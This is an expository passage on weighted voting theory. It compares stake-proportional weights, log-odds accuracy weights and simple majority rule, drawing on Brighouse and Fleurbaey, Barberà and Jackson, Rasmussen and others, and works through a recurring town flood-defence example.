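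The last column shows why the weights have to change from pair to pair. If each resident has a single weight, equal to the gap between her best and worst sites, the cycle comes back. Ada cares a lot about avoiding South but hardly at all about choosing between North and Mill. Her fixed weight of 9 still lets her and Cora impose North on Ben, who loses 6 while they gain 3 together. Averaging each person's stakes over the three pairs doesn't help either, since the averages are 6, 4 and about 3.3, and any two still outweigh the third. Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede that splitting every decision into pairs may be tedious.

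They mention a related paradox, in which a series of referendums leaves everybody worse off. Suppose the three residents vote on three unrelated proposals, each of which would give a different resident a gain of 3 and the other two a loss of 1 each. Simple majority rejects all three proposals by two votes to one, although passing all of them would leave everyone better off by 1. Under stake weights, each proposal passes by 3 to 2.

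### Whose scale, and which theory of justice?

None of this works unless one person's stakes can be compared with another's. Suppose all of Cora's numbers are multiplied by three. Her ranking of the sites and the relative sizes of her preferences stay the same, but the totals become 15, 14 and 20, and South moves from last place to first. To know which set of numbers is right, the town has to compare Cora's gains with Ada's and Ben's.

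If *f* is a straight line, the town only needs to compare gains and losses. With any other *f*, it must also know how well off people are to begin with, because the weight a gain produces depends on the starting point.

Social choice theorists have long known that such comparisons make it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, which applies to rules that use only people's rankings. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe their theorem as little more than another illustration of this. They think its novelty is that it puts the comparisons into the votes themselves, whereas other writers had used them only to calculate social welfare.

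They argue that the common scale should measure stakes according to a general theory of justice, because weights based on any other measure would sometimes work against justice. They cite Gustaf Arrhenius as a defender of the opposite view. The economist Yaron Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, instead interprets a stake as a person's willingness to pay for the option she prefers. The two measures can give very different results. By willingness to pay, an engineer who would pay £5,000 to keep a river view has a larger stake than a resident whose home is at risk but who can afford only £2,000.

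A strongly concave *f* tends to give more votes to the poor, which may seem odd. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that older voting systems also tied votes to wealth, but gave more votes to the rich, partly on the theory that political decisions concerned only taxpayers. They leave open whether weights based on poverty would be a good remedy in an unequal society.

The theorem also assumes that people know which option is better for them, but they don't have to be selfish. If somebody correctly judges which option is better overall and votes for it, she only adds weight to that option.

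### When the group knows only the expected stakes

A town might know that floods matter more to residents than to engineers without knowing exactly what each person would gain or lose. Azrieli works out the best rule for this situation. Let *a*ᵢ be the gain to expect for person *i* if it turns out that she prefers the embankment, and *b*ᵢ the gain to expect if she prefers the basin. If *S* is the set of people who vote for the embankment, the expected total is higher with the embankment when

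Σ *a*ᵢ over *S* > Σ *b*ᵢ over everyone else.

Adding Σ *b*ᵢ over *S* to both sides turns this into

Σ (*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) over *S* > Σ *b*ᵢ over everybody.

So each person's weight is *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, and the right-hand side is the total weight the embankment needs. If *a*ᵢ equals *b*ᵢ for each person, the weights are proportional to the expected stakes and the quota is one half. If the people the embankment harms lose three times as much as the others gain, the embankment needs three quarters of the weight. This rule has the same form as the optimal rule for voters whose accuracy depends on which option is correct. In both rules, a person's weight is the sum of the information each of their two possible votes would provide, and the quota adjusts for the asymmetry between those votes.

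This argument again assumes that voters are independent. If the town could learn something from Ada's vote about how strongly Ben feels, it could not calculate his weight without looking at her vote.

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, ask the same question about representatives, such as the ministers who vote for their countries in the Council of the European Union. A representative's vote doesn't show how many of her people agree with it or how much they care. The weight that maximizes expected total utility is her people's expected gains minus their expected losses if her side wins, given how she voted.

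This weight need not be proportional to population. In their example, two countries have one inhabitant each and another has three. Each inhabitant is equally likely to prefer either option, independently of the others, and gets 1 if the preferred option wins and −1 if it loses. The large country's representative votes with its majority. All three inhabitants agree a quarter of the time, which gives a surplus of 3, and otherwise they split two to one, which gives a surplus of 1. The expected surplus is 1.5, so the best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries can then outvote the remaining one.

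Weights proportional to population (1, 1 and 3) would let the large country decide every vote, and the expected total would be 1.5, compared with 1.75 under the best weights. A direct vote of all five inhabitants would give 1.875.

The answer for real countries depends on how much their people think alike. Barberà and Jackson divide each population into blocks that are independent of one another and whose members always agree.

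- If blocks are the same size everywhere, a larger country has more of them, and they partly cancel out. The best weight then grows roughly with the square root of population. With blocks of one million people, Germany gets 7.3 and France 6.2, although Germany has 83 blocks and France 59.
- If every country has the same number of blocks, the best weight is proportional to population.

The weights in the Nice Treaty of 2000 fit the square-root pattern closely (an R² of 96%, against 81% for population). A draft constitution of 2003 proposed weights proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson don't say which is better, because that depends on how opinion divides within countries. They think the smallest countries have fewer blocks than the largest, which suggests that weights should rise less than proportionally with population, though perhaps somewhat faster than its square root.

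They also calculate what stakes would justify each treaty's threshold. The Nice Treaty required 73.9% of the voting weight for a change, which is efficient if opponents typically lose about three times as much as supporters gain. The draft constitution's 65% threshold implies a ratio of about 1.9.

A higher total can come with very unequal treatment. In the three-country example with equal-sized blocks, a large country with five blocks has a weight of 1.875, so the two small countries can outvote it together. With seven blocks, its weight is 2.186 and it decides alone. The expected benefit to someone in a small country then falls from 0.25 to 0, on a scale where a coin toss gives everyone 0 and always getting one's way gives 0.5. The rule maximizes the total regardless of how evenly it is spread, except through any priority for the worse-off already built into the stakes.

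### What equal votes cost

Azrieli defines the price of "one person, one vote" as the percentage of the expected total benefit that a group loses by using the best rule that treats everybody alike instead of the best rule of any kind.

In the flood case, suppose each of the five people is equally likely to prefer either defence, independently of the others, and that each gains her stake if she gets the defence that is better for her and loses it if she doesn't. The expected total is 6 under stake weights and 5.25 under simple majority, which is 12.5% lower. The two rules disagree in only 6 of the 32 voting patterns, those in which two residents vote for one defence and the third resident and both engineers vote for the other.

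A percentage shortfall like this depends on which outcome counts as zero. If a person who doesn't get her way receives nothing instead of a loss, the totals are 10 and 9.625, a shortfall of under 4%.

Azrieli proves that the price rises as stakes become more unequal, if everyone is equally likely to prefer the embankment and each person's stake is the same whichever defence suits her. The price is highest when that probability is one half, because close votes are the ones that weights can change. In the worst case, one person has practically everything at stake and the others almost nothing. With 10,000 voters the price is then about 99%, so majority rule does barely better than a coin toss for that person. (It would be about half if her utility were set to zero for the option she doesn't want.) If people differ in how likely they are to prefer the embankment, making stakes more equal can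 raise the price.

A group that finds fractional votes unacceptable can instead restrict who votes. In the flood case, letting only the residents vote gives the same result as stake weights for every pattern of votes, because any two residents outweigh everyone else combined. *Optimal enfranchisement* (Fleurbaey and Lojkine 2025) finds that if people's opinions are statistically interchangeable before the vote, the best electorate is the people with the highest stakes, and it should be smaller when stakes are more concentrated.

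They also identify a reason to prefer a larger electorate. If everyone independently favours Yes with the same probability, and that probability is not one half, a larger electorate is more likely to make the right decision, as in Condorcet's theorem. For example, if each person has a 60% chance of being better off with Yes, the whole population's interests probably favour Yes, but a few high-stakes voters might happen to vote No.

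### One stake per voter and many options

The loss from equal votes is an average over the ways people might vote. Computer scientists more often study the worst case, using a measure called *distortion*. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to the (expected) total utility of the option the rule selects. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always picks the best option, and a distortion of 5 means that the winner may provide only a fifth of the best option's total utility.

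Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024) illustrate this in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* with a referendum on taller buildings. Ten percent of the residents are renters who may lose their homes, and each has a utility of 100 if the proposal passes and 0 if it fails. The rest are homeowners worried about property values, each with a utility of 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. The homeowners win the vote, so for every hundred residents, the town gets 90 units of utility when it could have had 1,000. Raising the renters' utility can make the ratio between these totals arbitrarily large, so without further information the distortion has no upper limit.

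With two options, stake weights bring the distortion down to 1, which restates the theorem. Flanigan and colleagues study the case with more options where the group knows only one number for each voter, such as the utility of her favourite option. They prove that no deterministic rule can then guarantee a distortion below *m* − 1, where *m* is the number of options.

Their proof uses a compromise option whose value can't be inferred from the voters' rankings and stakes. Suppose there are four options and three equally large groups of voters. Each group ranks a different option first, and all of them rank the compromise second. In one case, everybody values the compromise as much as their favourite. In the other, nobody gets anything from it. The rankings are the same in both cases and all voters have equal stakes, so the rule has to choose the same winner. If it chooses the compromise, the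 winner may be worthless. If it chooses one of the favourites, the total value may be only a third of what the compromise would have given.

Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first-place votes wins, comes very close to this limit. Suppose each voter's weight is the utility of her favourite option. The winner's supporters hold at least 1/*m* of the total weight, and their combined utility from the winner equals their combined weight. No option can provide more utility than the total weight, so the distortion is at most *m*. Most other common deterministic rules do much worse in the worst case, even with known stakes, because they can elect an option that no voter ranks first and that may be worth nothing to anyone.

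Rules that choose partly at random can lower the distortion to the order of √*m*. The researchers show that, for distortion, weighting people by the sum of their utilities is equivalent to the standard assumption that everyone's utilities add up to the same amount. Known results under that assumption therefore carry over, and *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) still gives √*m* as the best possible order.

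The pair-by-pair theorem requires a stake from each person for every pair of options. With ten options, that is 45 stakes per person. With only one stake per person, the distortion can reach at least 9.

On the other hand, the stakes don't have to be precise. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, for the natural ways of measuring stakes, overestimating people's stakes by factors of up to δ makes the distortion at most δ times larger. This bound can be too pessimistic for a particular group. In the flood case, the town only has to know that the decision matters more than twice as much to a resident as to an engineer, because any ratio above 2 gives the same winner in every pattern as the true ratio of 4.

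### If the town knows the stakes, why hold a vote?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reply, that people may know the size of a stake without knowing its direction, works well for two options but less well for three or more. For Ada, the stakes are 1 between North and Mill, 8 between Mill and South, and 9 between North and South. These distances are consistent only if Mill lies between the other two sites, so she must rank them North, Mill, South or the reverse. Anyone who learned which of any two sites she prefers would then know her whole ranking. The same is true for any number of options, because the distances between points on a line determine their arrangement except for its direction. Anyone who knew all of a person's pairwise stakes exactly would therefore know nearly everything about her preferences, and it is hard to see how they could have learned the stakes without asking her. With several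 options, the most plausible way to apply the theorem is to use rough stakes, but its guarantee against cycles then holds only approximately.

### Why weights and not power?

The principle of proportionality is about power, but the theorem is about weights, and the two can differ greatly. In the flood case, each engineer has one fourteenth of the total weight but no power, because any two residents together outweigh everyone else by 8 to 6.

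The town could try to make power proportional to stakes instead. If the others are equally likely to vote either way, an engineer's or a resident's vote decides the outcome with probability 0.375 under simple majority. Under stake weights, the probability is 0 for an engineer and 0.5 for a resident. One way to give an engineer exactly a quarter of a resident's power is to draw lots between the two rules, using simple majority with probability 4/13. The expected total of interests is then about 5.77, below the 6 that stake weights achieve, so making power proportional to stakes does not maximize the total.

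Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that small groups offer few ways of dividing power. With two voters and an ordinary voting rule, either one voter has all the power or both have equal shares, even though their weights can be in any proportion.

Their answer protects the theorem but is in tension with their other arguments. They say that everybody with a positive stake should have some power, and they appeal to equal respect and autonomy as well as to good outcomes. But in this town, the rule with the best outcomes gives the engineers no power. Since they treat the principle as a guideline, they could accept simple majority or the lottery here to include everyone, though this would lower the total.

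### Won't people exaggerate?

Once the weights are fixed, voters choosing between two options have no reason to lie, because voting for the option they prefer can never make it less likely to win, just as under simple majority. But if the town sets the weights by asking people how much they care, they have a reason to exaggerate. In the example at the start of this section, the embankment won by 8 to 6. If each engineer had claimed a stake of 3, the basin would have won by 10 to 8. Everyone has the same incentive, and if they all claim the maximum, every vote has equal weight again.

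Where outside evidence such as a flood map exists, using it avoids the problem. Abstention can also help a little. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a 40% minority with high stakes facing a 60% majority with low stakes. If everyone in the minority votes and more than a third of the majority stays at home, the minority wins under equal votes, as it should on their principle.

A more systematic approach makes people choose where to use their influence. In *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda*, Casella and Gelman (2008) propose giving each voter one ordinary vote on every proposal on a ballot, plus one bonus vote to use on any of them. The scheme is a simple variant of "storable votes", which let people save votes for the decisions they care about most. In earlier experiments by Casella and colleagues, people cast more votes when they cared more.

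If intensities follow the same distribution for every proposal, the only equilibrium is for each voter to use the bonus vote on the proposal that matters most to her. This benefits her, but it also makes the outcomes of the other votes less predictable for her, so the bonus vote shouldn't be too powerful. Casella and Gelman's formulas imply that with two proposals, and intensities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bonus vote worth one ordinary vote increases majority rule's advantage over a coin toss by about 5%. A bonus vote worth more than six ordinary votes leaves voters worse off than having no bonus vote.

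In large electorates, the improvement per person shrinks towards zero if supporters and opponents care equally on average. It persists if the electorate is evenly split and one side clearly cares more, which is also when majority rule is least informative. Casella and Gelman cite a study of more than 800 California ballot propositions, which found that electorates were typically evenly divided.

*Democracy beyond majoritarianism* describes a later variant by Macias, in which people lose only the votes they cast for winning options. In simulations, it gave minorities some influence and reduced the total only slightly.

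Flanigan and colleagues let voters divide their influence more finely. Each voter chooses a weight for every election on the ballot, and the squares of her weights may add up to no more than 1. Suppose she has stakes of 4 and 3 in two elections, and believes that her chance of deciding either one is proportional to the weight she puts on it. She maximizes 4*w*₁ + 3*w*₂ by choosing weights of 0.8 and 0.6, which are in the same ratio as her stakes. This proportional split depends on squaring the weights, because if the weights themselves had to add up to 1, she would put everything on the first election.

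But someone with stakes of 40 and 30 would also choose 0.8 and 0.6. The votes show how a person's stakes compare with one another, but not how they compare with anybody else's. The researchers propose choosing the ballot so that everybody has about the same total at stake, for example by combining a question about public transport with one about repairing potholes. They admit that this gets difficult with more than two groups, for example when some drivers live next to a proposed transit stop. If total stakes differ by a factor of at most δ, the distortion in each election is at most δ*m*², which is finite but large when there are many candidates.

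*Quadratic voting* tries to use money to compare people's stakes directly. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl argue that one person, one vote fails to give proportional weight to people with stronger interests, and they count ordinary weighted voting among the remedies that have "badly" misfired. In the theoretical version of their scheme, *v* votes cost *v*² units of money. If each vote has a chance *c* of changing the outcome, a person with stake *s* who buys *v* votes gets an expected benefit of *csv* and pays *v*². She does best by buying *cs*/2 votes, so people buy votes in proportion to their stakes as long as they all have the same estimate of *c*.

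This works only if a unit of money is worth the same to everyone. Suppose a resident has four times an engineer's stake but is poor enough that each pound matters four times as much to her as to him. She will buy as many votes as he does. Flanigan and colleagues also make this objection and conclude that mechanisms based on money may not recover stakes at all. An equal budget of voting credits removes the effect of wealth, but it brings back the problem of people who have more at stake on every question.

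Fixed budgets are also open to a philosophical objection. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, start from the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. They argue that a person's weight in a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects her, whatever weight she has in other decisions. Under a budget, a resident who faces both a flood and the closure of her only bus route has to give up votes on one issue to use them on the other, although her stake in one doesn't reduce her stake in the other.

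## What happens to stake weights when people misjudge their interests?

If everyone is equally likely to misjudge their own interests, stake weights are still the best weights, although the group will sometimes choose the worse option. If some people judge better than others, each person's weight should be their stake multiplied by 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the probability that they judge their own interests correctly. Both claims assume that people's interests are independent and equally likely to favour either option.

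For the theorem in the last section, Brighouse and Fleurbaey assume that every individual always votes according to her interests. In the example that introduced the theorem, the embankment won by 8 to 6 under stake weights. If each person were right about her own interests only 80% of the time, the embankment would win with probability 0.70.

In her doctoral thesis, *Democracy and the Common Good* (2013), the philosopher Katharina Berndt Rasmussen defends votes in proportion to stakes and asks when fallible voters will still almost certainly choose the option that is best overall. "Best overall" can mean the larger plain total of people's interests or the larger prioritarian sum.

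### Equal stakes

Rasmussen starts with people who have equal stakes, so stake weighting is the same as simple majority rule. If everyone votes for the option she thinks is best overall, everyone is answering the same question, and Condorcet's theorem applies directly.

Self-interested voters answer different questions, since each judges which option is best for herself. Applying the theorem to them means scoring each vote by whether it goes to the option that is best overall. People who gain from that option vote for it with probability *q*. People who lose from it vote for it only by mistake, with probability 1 − *q*. At *q* = 0.75, a person on the losing side has an accuracy of only 0.25 on the overall question, because she judges her own interests correctly 75% of the time.

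With equal stakes, the people who gain from the better option are the majority. If they make up a share *g* of the group, the average accuracy on the overall question is

*gq* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *q*) = 1/2 + (2*g* − 1)(2*q* − 1)/2.

This is above one half whenever both *g* and *q* are. Owen, Grofman and Feld had generalized Condorcet's theorem to voters of unequal accuracy, showing that a large enough group will almost certainly choose the better option if the voters' average accuracy is above one half. Rasmussen notes that Miller published an equivalent result in 1986.

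The more evenly a group's interests divide, the more voters it needs to choose the better option reliably. With *q* = 0.6 and a 60–40 split, the average accuracy is 0.52. A thousand voters choose the better option about 90% of the time, and ten thousand almost always do. With a 51–49 split, the average accuracy is 0.502, and ten thousand voters choose the better option about 66% of the time. If the larger side never leads by more than one person, adding voters lowers the probability towards one half. This case fails the theorem's requirement that average accuracy not fall as the group grows. A mistake matters less when the split is narrow, because the two totals are nearly equal.

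Rasmussen next mixes the two kinds of voter by changing people's aims one at a time. If someone in the majority starts voting for the common good instead of her own, nothing changes, because the two coincide. If someone in the minority makes the same switch, her accuracy on the overall question rises from 1 − *q* to *q*, which helps the group.

This step assumes that a person can judge what is best for everybody as well as she can judge what is best for herself. That seems optimistic, since the first task requires her to know about other people's lives. The thesis discusses an example from Wolff in which option *x* is better for 40% of a group, who all vote for it. Option *y* is better for the other 60%, who vote for the common good, but a fifth of them mistake *x* for the common good. So *x* wins with 52% of the vote, whereas *y* would have won if everyone had voted selfishly and without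 error. Rasmussen attributes this to the mistakes rather than the mixture of motives, because the average accuracy on the overall question is 0.48.

If people also differ in accuracy, the majority in a small group can be wrong more often than right, even when average accuracy is above one half. In an example from Grofman, Owen and Feld, three voters have accuracies of 1, 0.28 and 0.28. Their average is 0.52, but a majority is right with probability only 0.48. A theorem by Philip Boland rules out such cases if the average is at least 1/2 + 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of voters. This threshold is two thirds for three voters and 0.5005 for a thousand.

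### Bundles of votes

When stakes are unequal, we also can't apply the same theorems by treating each vote as a separate voter. Suppose one person has three times the stake of each of two others and so gets three votes to their one each. Her three votes are not independent, because if one is right, the other two must be right too. The two extra votes therefore add weight but no information.

Rasmussen shows how much this can matter with five voters whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.9, 0.41, 0.4 and 0.4. Their average accuracy of 0.602 satisfies Boland's condition, so if they vote independently, the majority must be right with a probability above 0.602. The exact probability is 0.703. She then makes the second voter copy the first and the fifth copy the fourth.

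| How the five vote | Average accuracy | Probability that the majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 0.602 | 0.703 |
| In two leader–follower pairs, plus the third voter | 0.602 | 0.598 |
| In the same pairs, with the third voter always opposing the less accurate pair | 0.640 | 0.900 |

With the two pairs, the group has only three separate judgments, and any two that agree decide the outcome. The probability of a correct decision falls to 0.5978, just below the average voter's accuracy. The same calculation applies to three people with stakes of 2, 1 and 2, because a follower has the same effect as an extra vote in a bundle.

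In the last row, the third voter's accuracy must rise to 0.6, because he is right whenever the less accurate pair is wrong. Either he or that pair is always right, so the group is right whenever the first two voters are. She concludes that disagreement between people can offset the harm done by bundles.

For a general result, she uses a theorem by Krishna Ladha that allows votes to be correlated. She concludes that stake weighting selects the best option with near certainty if

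- the average vote, counting every vote in every bundle, is more likely than not to go to that option;
- there are enough votes;
- the votes are, on average, only "tolerably correlated".

The third condition needs care. Suppose that 10,000 residents each have a stake of 1, that the embankment is better for 6,000 of them, and that everyone has *q* = 0.6. The embankment wins almost every time. Now add a landowner with a stake of 1,000, for whom the embankment is also better, and who is also right 60% of the time. If she votes for the basin by mistake, her thousand votes outweigh the embankment's expected lead of about 400 among the residents. The town now chooses the better option only 60% of the time, although the total stake in its favor has grown. The average correlation between votes is still tiny, because fewer than 1% of all pairs of votes are both hers. The risk depends on how large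 the biggest bundles of votes are compared with the expected lead.

In *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, Häggström, Kalai and Mossel define a voter's effect as a weighted version of the correlation between her vote and the outcome. They prove that a law of large numbers holds for weighted majority rule if every individual effect is small. The landowner's effect is large, because the town does what she votes for nearly every time. As Rasmussen points out, giving everybody a hundred times as many votes would not help, because it would only make each person's bundle of votes larger.

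Ladha also shows that a group does better than its average member if the probability that two randomly chosen votes are both right stays within a certain limit. This result is more useful for committees, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and it can be very strict. Even the independent version of the five-voter example fails it, with a probability of 0.348 against a limit of 0.311, although that group easily outperforms its average member.

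People can also make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence. In another example from the thesis, three voters share evidence that is equally likely to be good or misleading. Each voter is right with probability 0.9 if the evidence is good and 0.3 if it is misleading, or 0.6 overall. The majority is right with probability 0.972 and 0.216 in those two cases, or 0.594 overall. More voters would bring this closer to one half, because a large group would nearly always be right with good evidence and nearly always wrong with misleading evidence.

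Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a jury theorem for voters who share evidence, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Rasmussen could not extend it to unequal stakes because it rules out votes that directly determine one another, as the votes in a bundle do. The theorem also assumes that all voters are equally accurate on the overall question. For self-interested voters, that would mean that everyone on the losing side is worse than a coin toss at judging their own interests, which Rasmussen calls "rather artificial". Her argument therefore doesn't cover people who have unequal stakes and share evidence, which is probably the most common situation.

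She ends up recommending the rule mainly for large electorates. Small groups need much higher accuracy to come close to certainty.

### Are stakes still the best weights?

A rule that chooses the better option most of the time may not be the best rule available. Rasmussen takes weights proportional to stakes as given and asks how well they perform. One can also ask which weights would maximize the expected total of interests when people make mistakes.

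Suppose a resident has a stake *s*, and before the vote she is equally likely to be better off with either defence. She identifies the better one with probability *q*, whichever it is. If she votes for the embankment, then by Bayes' theorem it is better for her with probability *q*. Building it instead of the basin would therefore benefit her by *s* with probability *q* and harm her by *s* with probability 1 − *q*. The expected benefit is

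*qs* − (1 − *q*)*s* = *s*(2*q* − 1).

If she votes for the basin, the expected benefit of the embankment is the same amount with a minus sign. If people's interests and mistakes are independent, nobody else's vote changes this estimate, so the town can add the estimates up. Let *A* be the set of people who vote for the embankment and *B* the set who vote for the basin. Given all the votes, the expected advantage of the embankment is

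Σ *s*ᵢ(2*q*ᵢ − 1) over *A* − Σ *s*ᵢ(2*q*ᵢ − 1) over *B*.

The town does best to build the embankment when this is positive. That is weighted majority rule with weights of *s*(2*q* − 1), and no other way of using the votes gives a higher expected total.

This calculation resembles Barberà and Jackson's theorem on representatives, in which a representative's best weight is also an expected surplus. In one of their illustrations, 62% of a country agrees with its representative and 38% disagrees, so her vote represents a net 24% of the population. Similarly, a resident with *q* = 0.62 gets a weight equal to 24% of her stake. Barberà and Jackson do not discuss people who misjudge their own interests, but a voter who does is like a representative who sometimes votes against her only constituent. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) also finds that a delegate's best weight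 is the expected margin in her state, because she acts against the minority there.

If everyone has the same *q* above one half, the factor 2*q* − 1 cancels out, so stake weights are still the best weights, however unreliable people are. Mistakes only reduce the town's expected gain. In the flood case, the expected totals of 6 under stake weights and 5.25 under simple majority fall to 4.8 and 4.2 at *q* = 0.9, and to 1.2 and 1.05 at *q* = 0.6. Simple majority gives 12.5% less than stake weights in all three cases.

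Differences in accuracy do change the best weights. Suppose one resident has studied what each defence would do to her own street and has *q* = 0.95, while the other four people have *q* = 0.6. Her weight should be 3.6, compared with 0.8 for each of the other residents and 0.2 for each engineer. She outweighs the other four combined, so she should decide alone, which gives an expected total of 3.6. Under stake weights, any two residents can outvote everybody else, and the expected total is 2.6. The other residents' interests still count as much as hers, but their votes are less reliable evidence of those interests.

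The derivation also needs no correction for bundles of votes. It treats each person's vote as a single piece of evidence about her, so it requires independence between people but not between the votes in one person's bundle. In the landowner's town, different weights could still do better if the residents' interests tend to coincide, because one resident's vote would then be evidence about another's interests.

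Rasmussen discusses Gustaf Arrhenius's suggestion that people with more at stake may try harder to find out what suits them. She finds that this could be quite harmful, because a well-informed person on the losing side votes more reliably against the option that is best overall. This is true if we already know which side the voter is on. But averaged over both sides she could be on, better judgment never lowers the expected total benefit under stake weights, provided that interests are independent and equally likely to point either way. Under those conditions, she votes for each option half the time however accurate she is, so better judgment leaves her influence unchanged and makes her vote match her interests more often.

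The expected total can also conflict with the probability of choosing the better option, which she measures. Suppose one person has a stake of 10 and *q* = 0.6, and three others each have a stake of 3 and *q* = 0.95. He votes for the embankment and they vote for the basin. His stake is larger than theirs combined, so the option that is better for him has the larger total, and there is a 0.6 probability that this is the embankment. A group that wants to be right as often as possible should therefore build the embankment. But if he is right, the embankment will probably be better by only 1, and if he is wrong, it will probably be worse by 19. The embankment's expected advantage is 2 − 3 × 2.7 = −6.1, so a group that cares about people's interests should build the basin.

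### Why 2*q* − 1 has an upper limit and the log-odds do not

The table compares the two ways of turning accuracy into weight. The log-odds column applies when the same answer is correct for everybody, and the 2*q* − 1 column gives the fraction of her stake that a voter should receive as weight.

| Accuracy (*p* or *q*) | 2*q* − 1 | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
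| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite |

When everyone is judging the same fact, one person's vote is evidence about what is right for the whole group. If she can't be wrong, the group should follow her against any number of fallible opponents, so no finite weight is high enough. When interests diverge and are independent, her vote is evidence only about her own interests. Even if it shows with certainty which option is better for her, the group can gain at most her stake by acting on it.

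When voters are judging a single fact, raising one voter's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 makes her odds of being right eleven times as high and more than doubles her log-odds weight. The same improvement raises her weight by less than a quarter when voters' interests diverge, because it lowers the chance that she votes against her own interests only from 10% to 1%. With equal stakes, a voter with accuracy 0.99 should then outweigh four opponents with accuracy 0.6, compared with eleven if they were all judging a single fact.

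When all voters are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, their log-odds are almost exactly 2(2*q* − 1), so the choice of formula matters little. It matters most when a few people are far more accurate than the others.

Like the log-odds, 2*q* − 1 is negative for someone who is usually wrong, in this case about her own interests. Her vote would then count against the option she chose for her own benefit, which seems harder to justify to her than reversing her opinion on a shared question. Romaniega Sancho sets both the upper and lower limits on accuracy weights by assumption. When interests diverge, the upper limit follows from the group's aim, and only negative weights have to be ruled out by a separate assumption.

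A bounded weight also makes uncertainty about accuracy less of a problem. Because the formula is linear in *q*, the town can use its average estimate of *q*. Suppose the town starts out treating every value of *q* as equally likely, and a resident then judges her own interests correctly twenty times out of twenty. The average estimate is 21/22, which gives her about 91% of her stake as weight. Her raw score would give her 100%, so the choice of estimate makes little difference.

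Such records would be hard to obtain, however, because people live with only one of the two options, and it is often unclear afterwards whether the other would have suited them better. If the town has no evidence about who judges their own interests well, it should use the same estimate of *q* for everybody, which leads back to stake weights.

If a person's stake varies from one decision to the next, multiplying her average stake by her average value of 2*q* − 1 can give the wrong weight. Suppose a resident has a stake of 1 in half of all decisions and 7 in the other half. She guesses when little is at stake (*q* = 0.5) and thinks carefully when a lot is (*q* = 0.9). Her average stake is 4 and her average accuracy is 0.7, so multiplying the averages gives a weight of 1.6. But if the town can't tell which kind of decision it is facing, her weight should be the average of *s*(2*q* − 1) over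 the two kinds, which is 2.8.

The formula also changes if the town already has reason to think that one option suits most people. Suppose that, before anyone votes, each resident has an 80% chance of being better off with the embankment, and *q* = 0.6 for everyone. If a resident votes for the basin, the embankment is still better for her with probability 0.73. The town should therefore build the embankment even if everyone votes against it, because the residents' judgments are too unreliable to outweigh the town's earlier evidence.

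## How do the two rules conflict when the best-informed people have the least at stake?

Each rule can do much worse than the other. In the flood case, the engineers know the most and the residents have the most to lose. If the same defence is better for everybody, log-odds weights give almost three times the expected benefit of stake weights. If people's interests diverge and everyone knows her own, log-odds weights give a third less than stake weights. If people know their own interests imperfectly, one person, one vote can do better than both.

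### Three versions of the flood decision

Suppose first that the choice is a common-interest decision, with accuracies of 0.9 for the engineers and 0.6 for the residents.

Suppose instead that interests diverge. Each person is equally likely to be better off with either defence, independently of the others, and votes for the one better for her.

The third version is like the second, except that people can misjudge their own interests. Each engineer judges their own interests correctly with probability 0.9, and each resident with probability 0.6, perhaps because working out which streets will stay dry requires some knowledge of hydrology.

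In all three versions, a person gains her stake if the town builds the defence that is better for her and loses it otherwise. A coin toss would give an expected total of 0, and the most the group can gain is 14. These are the expected totals, calculated for this example:

| Situation | Log-odds weights | Simple majority | Stake weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common interest | 11.95 | 10.55 | 4.14 |
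| Divergent interests, known perfectly | 4.0 | 5.25 | 6.0 |
| Divergent interests, known with accuracy 0.9 and 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

For the first row, let *P* be the probability that the group chooses correctly. The group gains 14 with probability *P* and loses 14 otherwise, so the expected total is 14(2*P* − 1). The three rules are right with probability 0.927, 0.877 and 0.648. Stake weights do badly because they leave the engineers with no power.

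The other two rows depend on voting power. When a person's vote doesn't change the outcome, the outcome is equally likely to suit her or not, so her expected benefit is zero. When her vote decides the outcome, she gets the defence she voted for, which is worth *s*(2*q* − 1) to her on average. Her overall expected benefit is therefore *s*(2*q* − 1) times her voting power.

| Rule | Power of each engineer | Power of each resident |
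| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds weights | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Simple majority | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Stake weights | 0 | 0.5 |

With perfect self-knowledge, log-odds weights give a total of 4, from 2 × 1 × 0.5 for the engineers plus 3 × 4 × 0.25 for the residents. With imperfect self-knowledge, equal weights are best because the residents' fourfold stake exactly offsets their lower accuracy, making *s*(2*q* − 1) equal to 0.8 for both an engineer (1 × 0.8) and a resident (4 × 0.2).

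### The votes on which the rules disagree

If the two engineers disagree with each other, all three rules follow the majority of the residents. The rules differ only when the engineers agree and at least two residents oppose them.

| Vote | Log-odds weights | Simple majority | Stake weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both engineers against all three residents | Engineers win | Residents win | Residents win |
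| Both engineers and one resident against two residents | Engineers' side wins | Engineers' side wins | Two residents win |

These three rules are the only possibilities if the town gives the two engineers equal positive weights, gives the three residents equal positive weights, and avoids ties. The result is the log-odds rule if an engineer's weight is more than 1.5 times a resident's, simple majority if the ratio is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the stake rule if it is below 0.5. The best ratio is about 5.4 when interests coincide, 0.25 when they diverge and everyone knows her own interests, and 1 in the third version.

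If the engineers' accuracy about their own interests stays at 0.9, the best rule depends on how accurately the residents judge theirs. The log-odds rule is best when the residents' accuracy is below about 0.57, simple majority is best from there to 0.7, and the stake rule is best above 0.7. So the stake rule can be best even if the residents judge their own interests less accurately than the engineers judge theirs.

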